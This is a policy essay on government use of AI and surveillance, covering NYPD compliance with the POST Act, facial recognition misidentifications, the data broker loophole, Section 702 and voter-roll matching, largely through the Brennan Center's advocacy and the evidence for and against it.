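A lawsuit over one program could not reveal what else the police were using. The Center therefore campaigned for the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, as its lawyer Ivey Dyson recalled in citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Ivey Dyson, Counsel on the Liberty and National Security Program*. The City Council passed the act in June 2020. It requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. The policy must cover what the tool can do, the rules for its use and any potential "disparate impacts" on groups protected by city human rights law. The police must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they start using a new tool, but neither the council nor the public can veto the tool.

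The act assigned annual audits to the police department's inspector general, an office of the kind the Center had proposed in 2012. In the first audit, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022), the inspector general found that the police had largely met the letter of the law by publishing 36 policies. But much of the language was boilerplate that often left out which agencies could see the data or how long the police would keep them, so the office could not judge whether officers were following the rules. Only five policies discussed whether the technology might affect some groups more than others, partly because the act's wording covered the impact of the policy rather than of the technology.

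The police had also grouped similar tools under single policies, which let them add a new tool to an existing group without giving the 90-day notice. They argued that tools with the same function did not need separate policies. In 2023 they introduced five technologies, including a robot dog called Digidog and a launcher that fires GPS trackers at cars, without issuing a new policy for any of them.

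In *NYPD Continues to Dodge Surveillance Transparency Laws* (2024), the Center wrote that the department's refusal to comply had made the law "toothless". It noted that the police had accepted only one of the inspector general's 15 recommendations from 2022, and that their internal rules for the GPS launcher contained restrictions missing from the public version. These are good examples, but the Center overstated its case when it wrote that the department groups "all technologies under one report". The department had 36 policies, which the inspector general criticized as too few and too vague.

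In April 2025 the New York City Council passed three amendments, according to its announcement. The first lets the Department of Investigation demand an itemised list of the police's surveillance tools and requires updates twice a year. The second requires a public facial recognition policy and twice-yearly audits of how the police use the technology, with the results posted online. The third requires the police to name the outside bodies that receive surveillance data and explain the safeguards for each. It also requires them to disclose safety risks and the tools' disparate impact, and to keep an internal record of data sharing. That record could show when federal immigration agencies receive local data.

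Compliance has improved since then. The police rewrote all their policies in February 2026. In the NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), published that April, the inspector general counted six of the 15 recommendations from 2022 as fully implemented and three as partly implemented. A policy for tactical robots now covers Digidog. The police had accepted the data-sharing record and the facial recognition audits but had not finished setting up either. They still refuse to give the inspector general the data access and retention terms in their vendor contracts.

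### The suit over social media monitoring

The POST Act requires the police to publish rules, but anyone who wants to see what officers did must still request records under FOIL. In January 2020 the Center requested records on how the police monitor social media. The department refused, reversed itself that September and then repeatedly missed deadlines. By late 2021 it had made two small releases, the second of 43 pages, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Verified Petition* (2023). The Center filed the petition in November 2023 to begin its lawsuit.

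The police agreed in a *Stipulation of Partial Settlement* (2024) to search the 2020 emails of people in 24 positions and to look for other records going back to 2011. The Center then objected to the redactions, complaining in its *Petitioner’s Reply Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the police had blacked out public posts and even the names of news articles that officers had read. The police cited the privacy of the people they had looked into, along with risks to life and to their investigative methods. Removing names would usually protect people who have an interest in keeping quiet that the police once examined their accounts, and the department had released one protest notice with the organiser's name on it. The two sides were still disputing the redactions in June 2025.

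### Facial recognition

To identify a stranger, police submit a picture, called a probe image, to software that compares it with a collection of photographs and returns the closest candidates. The danger is a false match, in which the software matches the faces of two different people. Larger collections make this more likely. An algorithm that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000 will produce about ten false matches when it compares one face with a million photographs.

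Dyson told the council that the police should disclose whether their tools are less accurate for people of some races or religions. EPIC goes further and wants police to stop using facial recognition immediately.

The evidence supports the concern about race. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The gaps varied widely, though, and some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference when searching a large collection of photos. These results give some support to the NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), which cites "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology". However, laboratory tests use better pictures than a typical security camera supplies.

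By January 2025 the Washington Post had identified at least eight Americans, most of them Black, whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. That April, the NYPD wrongly arrested Trevis Williams, a Black man from Brooklyn, after a match in an indecent exposure case in Manhattan. He was about eight inches taller and some 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. He spent more than two days in jail before the case was dropped, the New York Times reported.

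The department's main safeguard is that officers must treat a match only as a lead and confirm it. In Williams's case, the victim had picked him out of a photo lineup. That confirmation was weaker than it seemed, because the software finds people who look like the suspect, and a witness can also mistake one of them for the suspect.

Police have also had successes with facial recognition. PORAC's *AI in Law Enforcement* (2025), from a California police officers' association, describes an officer who ran a missing child's photograph through a facial recognition tool and found online advertisements featuring the child. The NYPD reported 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests in 2019, including matches in 68 murders and 66 rapes. These figures suggest that the technology has some use, but they count possible matches rather than correct ones and don't show how many cases detectives would have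 solved without it.

### Tools that combine many sources of data

In *The Dangers of Unregulated AI in Policing*, a brief the Center published in June 2025, Levinson-Waldman and Dyson argue that AI can magnify bias and error in police work and encourage departments to collect data in bulk. One of their concerns is software that combines separate databases to profile a person's habits and connections.

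Combining data can make weak evidence look strong. A speaker in the Carnegie Council's *Mapping the Impact of Data Fusion on Freedom, Security, and Human Rights* gives the example of a forecast that draws on past arrests, gunshot sensors and supposed gang locations. All three may reflect where police have always worked, even though they look like independent signs of danger.

New York police officers can search the department's gang database through the Domain Awareness System, which has been on every officer's phone since 2016. In 2023 the inspector general found that police had too little guidance on whom to add to the database and did not tell parents when they added a child. An officer on the street could therefore mistake a doubtful entry for an established fact. The police have since tightened the rules for adding and removing names. In 2026 Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch announced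 a new version of the Domain Awareness System, about which she had co-written an article in 2017. The advocacy group S.T.O.P. promptly condemned the new version.

Easy access also tempts individual officers to misuse these systems. Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports that a former officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty to using police databases and a network of licence plate cameras to track his wife, a mistress and romantic rivals. The camera company, Flock Safety, says misuse is rare and that its permanent logs help expose it. The logs can expose misuse only if someone reviews them, which is a good reason for the kind of audits the Center wants.

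### What disclosure has changed

Disclosure has changed what the NYPD publishes and some of the department's rules. In 2017 detectives had only a blurry picture of a man stealing beer. They thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they ran a facial recognition search with a photograph of Harrelson. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law revealed the episode in 2019. The NYPD at first rejected the inspector general's call for written limits on altering probe images but has since adopted them.

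Most of these changes came after the council made them compulsory. In March 2025, before the amendments passed, the police voluntarily accepted all ten of the inspector general's recommendations on drones, but they had at first accepted only one of the 15 from 2022. That earlier response supports the Center's view that a disclosure law needs precise duties and an auditor with access to the evidence. The inspector general's access seems to be improving. In 2024 the Center accused the police of withholding records from the inspector general, but in April 2026 the inspector general's office reported that it had received everything it requested for its open investigations.

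There is much less evidence that officers have changed what they do. The inspector general can mark a recommendation as implemented because the police have rewritten a policy, whether or not officers behave differently. The department has rejected a recommendation to add checks to its policies that would show whether officers use each tool as described. The facial recognition audits should help, but the inspector general proposed them to test whether officers follow the department's rules. An officer can follow every rule and still arrest the wrong person, so the audits could miss a case like Williams's.

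## Federal agencies: national security exemptions, bought data and matched records

The New York police must publish a policy for each surveillance tool they use. The FBI uses similar software, but the White House's rules on AI exempt the bureau's intelligence work. The Brennan Center has argued since 2023 for ending that exemption. It also wants Congress to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It opposes careless matching of government records, which can cause citizens to lose their voter registration.

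### The rules and the agencies they exempted

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write rules for agencies' use of AI. OMB published a draft within days and a final version, memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024. The rules were strictest for AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide whom officers investigate. An agency had to assess the likely harm, test the system in realistic conditions and check it for discrimination. It then had to monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a human review of decisions that harmed them. An agency that couldn't comply had to stop using the software unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

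These rules contained a national security exemption, a clause that frees intelligence or national security systems from requirements that bind other agencies. In her Senate statement, *AI Insight Forum: National Security* (Patel, 2023), Faiza Patel described how it worked with older exemptions. A 2022 law had already exempted the intelligence agencies from its AI requirements and the Defense Department from listing its AI systems. Other agencies could omit systems from their public lists to protect "sensitive law enforcement" or national security information. Their chief AI officers could also waive the safeguards if they found compliance would impede critical operations.

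The exemption affects many people inside the United States. The Brennan Center (2023) noted in its comments to OMB that, by statute, only the FBI's "intelligence elements" belong to the intelligence community, but the Bureau and the Director of National Intelligence treat the whole FBI as a member. The FBI uses facial recognition for criminal and intelligence work. Government auditors found that it had tested how often its system found a person who was in the database, but not how often it returned the wrong person. The FBI reasoned that the system could not produce false positives because it produced only leads. The auditors also found that 95 percent of agents with access to Clearview AI, which searches photographs collected from the internet, had received no training in it.

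In its comments, the Center asked OMB to apply comparable safeguards to intelligence agencies and national security systems. It wanted agencies to disclose that a system exists, what it can do and which rules govern it, unless a law clearly forbids disclosure. It also wanted OMB to review each omission from the public lists and publish the number of omissions by agency. The Center's summary, *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance*, also calls for tighter standards for waivers.

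In its comments, the Center also questioned the data behind government software. The Bureau of Prisons uses an algorithm called PATTERN to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, but it mainly predicts rearrest, which raises the same problem of bias as predictive policing. The Center argued that predicting reconviction would be fairer, but the necessary records are scattered among state courts and police departments.

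The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of its rules separate and secret. A foreign spy who knew what a system looked for could avoid it, and an agency can't easily consult the people it is secretly watching. Biden officials also feared falling behind China. *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) reports that one official warned of "strategic surprise" if the government failed to adopt AI. These reasons justify keeping some test results secret but not skipping the tests, because an untested system can send analysts after the wrong people while a real threat goes unnoticed.

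### Two presidents' memoranda

In his order, Biden had promised a separate memorandum for national security systems. In a 2024 letter, the Brennan Center and other groups asked the White House to use M-24-10 as the baseline for that memorandum. They wanted the memorandum to ban or heavily restrict AI uses such as predictive policing and social media monitoring, and to let outsiders oversee the agencies.

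Biden issued the memorandum that October, with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required safeguards for others that could seriously affect people. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. In Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a Center author later called the framework an important step forward, but objected that agencies had too much discretion over the safeguards and largely policed themselves.

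Patel had asked Congress either to extend the powers of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, or to create a new body for AI. Congress did neither. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

Trump also repealed Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, but many of the safeguards for ordinary agencies survived. OMB's replacement guidance, M-25-21, issued in April 2025, still requires testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. It no longer explicitly requires agencies to look for discrimination, and it keeps the national security exemption. That July, Trump ordered agencies to buy only AI models that are ideologically neutral. The Brennan Center argued that the policy would in practice make companies conform to his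 administration's ideology.

On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum states that earlier rules created "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. But it has no list of banned uses or required safeguards like the one in Biden's framework, as EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out. The Center author similarly objected in Just Security that the memorandum didn't explain how agencies should carry out its promises.

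The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy and a classified annex. The policy is supposed to follow M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". This requirement could bring national security systems closer to the ordinary rules, as the Center had asked in 2023, but the officials writing the policy decide what is appropriate.

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their AI. The Council on Foreign Relations links this provision to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had barred the military from using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to lift those limits, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the limits were unnecessary because law and policy already forbid mass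 surveillance of Americans. The Center author replied that this depends on what counts as surveillance, since the government doesn't count the data it buys.

### The data broker loophole

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended that reasoning to shorter periods. But agencies can buy similar records from data brokers, companies that collect personal information, often from phone apps, and sell it. Buying data that the government would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain is known as the data broker loophole.

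Federal agencies have bought a great deal of data this way. Motherboard reported in 2020 that the military's Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $420,000 for data from tens of millions of phones, partly to monitor compliance with pandemic curfews, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the Justice Department buys commercial data for law enforcement, according to slides from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026).

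Agencies argue that *Carpenter* applies when the government compels a company to surrender records, and that a broker sells them willingly. But a person who shares their location with a weather app doesn't clearly agree to share it with the FBI. When the Biden White House opposed a ban on such purchases in 2024, it also noted that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data. That is a real disadvantage for an intelligence agency, but it is less persuasive as a defence of ordinary police work, because police, unlike advertisers, can arrest the people whose places of worship they learn from the data.

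AI makes the data more valuable by reducing the labour needed to understand it. Older software usually linked records through a shared detail, such as a name or telephone number. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to connect people across government and commercial databases. A language model can also identify someone from the content and style of their writing. Researchers have used such models to match pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and to identify some interview participants whose personal details had been redacted.

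An analyst can also start with a trait and ask the model who in a large collection of data seems to share it. The Center's example is a search for people likely to join a protest against ICE. The model may guess wrong, and an analyst may accept its answer because ignoring a warning feels riskier than acting on a false one. The studies show what the technology can do, but it is unknown how often agencies use it this way, partly because the Defense Department has not disclosed the extent of its data purchases.

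The Center argues that if the government needs a warrant to compel disclosure of data, it should also need one to buy that data from a broker. In 2024, the House passed a bill that would require this, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate never voted on it. The Center also supports the broader Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would ban federal purchases of Americans' data from brokers, according to the Office of Rep. Lofgren.

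### The fight over Section 702

Supporters of a ban on purchases hoped to attach it to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This collection includes their messages with Americans, which the FBI can search. The surveillance court found "persistent and widespread" FBI violations of the search rules, including searches for people arrested at protests. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a warrant to read Americans' communications in this collection, except in emergencies.

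Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, by the same Center author, explains how AI could weaken the existing limits. The rules on searches apply when an analyst enters an American's name, email address or other identifier, and the system records the search. If the analyst instead asked a language model who is organising a protest, it could find the same person without an identifier. The model might also identify an American whose name analysts had removed from a report. Agencies could reduce the problem by recording every question and every person the model names in reply, but they would have to apply the privacy rules to its answers as well as to search terms.

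Congress came close to requiring warrants in 2024, when an amendment failed on a tie of 212 to 212, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. In April 2026 the House passed a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement, but the Senate did not take it up, and Congress instead passed two short extensions, The Washington Times (2026) reported. In June the House rejected another extension, 198 to 218, and the law expired the next day. Many Democrats voted no because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with little intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence, according to the Associated Press article *Spy law on track to lapse after Congress fails to act* (2026). The vote is therefore poor evidence that Congress supports the Center's reforms.

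The surveillance continued after the lapse because existing court approvals last until March 17, 2027. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse posed limited security risks and that the court could quickly compel a reluctant company to cooperate. The risk will grow if Congress doesn't act before the approvals expire, because the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*.

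After Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, supporters of the program tried to renew it before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702". One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The Center and 26 other groups objected in a November 12 letter because they wanted an open vote on reforms, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the matter was still unresolved on November 20.

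### DOGE and immigration screening

The government also holds large amounts of data that people provided when paying taxes or claiming benefits. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk initially led, sought access to these records at many agencies. That March, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing them. The Center objects to such pooling because the government can take information people gave for one purpose and use it against them for another. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts such sharing, but with many exceptions.

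Better data sharing can prevent waste. The Treasury, for example, needs death records to avoid paying people who have died. That requires only a narrow comparison of two databases, not broad access to both. Courts have not settled how much access DOGE could have. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let its staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that a DOGE employee at Social Security had signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to use voter rolls to overturn election results. Social Security said it had found no evidence that the group received its data.

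Immigration agencies have tried to draw conclusions from such data for years. In 2017 ICE wanted software that would predict whether a visa applicant would contribute to society or commit a crime. The Center helped organise opposition from computer scientists, who said no software could reliably do this, and ICE dropped the idea in 2018. In 2025 ICE hired Palantir to build ImmigrationOS, a system for selecting and tracking people for deportation. The State Department reportedly began a program called "Catch and Revoke", which used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas.

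Patel cited the government's own evidence that social media screening adds little. In a 2016 brief, Homeland Security reported that it produced no clear links to national security concerns, even for refugee applicants whom other checks had flagged. Intelligence officials later concluded that collecting visa applicants' account names added "no value" to screening. A public threat may still be worth investigating, and officers can't read every applicant's posts. Newer language models interpret posts better than the tools of 2016 did, but correctly interpreting a sarcastic post still doesn't show whether its writer is dangerous.

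The Center's side has had mixed results in court. In 2019 the Center and the Knight First Amendment Institute sued over a rule that requires nearly all visa applicants to list their social media accounts, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023. In September 2025, in a case brought by university professors, another judge ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The ruling addressed the officials' reasons for targeting people but not the software that helped find them.

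### How voter-roll matching goes wrong

Voter rolls are the clearest example of how matching records can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Starting in 2005, Kansas ran a program called Crosscheck, which compared participating states' rolls to find people registered in more than one state. It looked for records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. At its peak, it covered more than two dozen states.

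Two people share a name and birth date more often than most people expect. Suppose two states each have 1,000 voters called John Smith, and none of them is registered in both. Comparing each John Smith in one state with each one in the other gives one million pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, each pair has a 1 in 21,900 chance of sharing one. One million divided by 21,900 is about 46, so matching on name and birth date would produce about 46 apparent double registrations, all of them false. Also requiring the last four digits of the Social Security number to match would cut the expected number to about 0.005.

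Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated in *One Person, One Vote* (2020) that about one voter in 4,000 voted twice in the 2012 presidential election, though errors in the records might account for some of those cases. They also tested a proposed rule for cleaning the rolls, which would delete the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date. Using data that included partial Social Security numbers, they found that the rule could block about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

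That estimate is an argument against automatic deletion, but states still need to clean their rolls. In 2012 the Pew Center on the States estimated that 24 million registrations were invalid or significantly inaccurate, mostly because people had moved or died. Old entries waste money and can lead officials to mail ballots to the wrong address. Federal law requires states to make a reasonable effort to remove them. But before removing someone who appears to have moved, a state must generally get the voter's confirmation or send a notice and wait through two federal elections. When Indiana tried to skip those steps for voters flagged by Crosscheck, the Center helped challenge the state law in court, and a federal appeals court ruled against Indiana in 2021. Kansas had suspended Crosscheck in 2019.

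The activists who filed mass challenges in 2022 relied on similar matching. In Georgia, a handful of them challenged nearly 100,000 registrations, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). A newer program, EagleAI, compares voter rolls with data such as online obituaries, business addresses and prison records, then helps users fill in challenge forms with a few clicks. Its makers advertise its use of AI, though the Center could not determine how its algorithms work. Even a simple program can overwhelm a county office if it is used to file thousands of challenges just before a deadline.

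The Center wants states to accept private challenges only from people with firsthand knowledge that a voter is ineligible, which would exclude challenges based on database matches. The rule would also exclude some accurate challenges, but an activist who finds an obituary can still send it to election officials, who have better records to check it against. For officials' own AI tools, the Center proposes human review and minimum standards for accuracy and data quality.

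The federal government has since become the largest source of such checks. In 2025 Homeland Security expanded SAVE, a system for verifying immigration status that is unrelated to the SAVE Act, so that states could check whole voter rolls against Social Security data. The Center warned that outdated records could make citizens look ineligible. Many immigrants become citizens without telling Social Security, so even a correct match can wrongly suggest that a voter is not a citizen. In November 2025 a federal judge declined to suspend the expanded system while a lawsuit continued.

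When very few voters are noncitizens, even a check with a low error rate can flag more citizens than noncitizens. If a roll of 10 million people includes 1,000 noncitizens, a check that catches all of them but wrongly flags one citizen in 1,000 will also flag about 10,000 citizens. In October 2025 Texas announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens among more than 18 million registered voters. Officials in Travis County found that about a quarter of the 97 people on their list had proved their citizenship when they registered at a driver's licence office.
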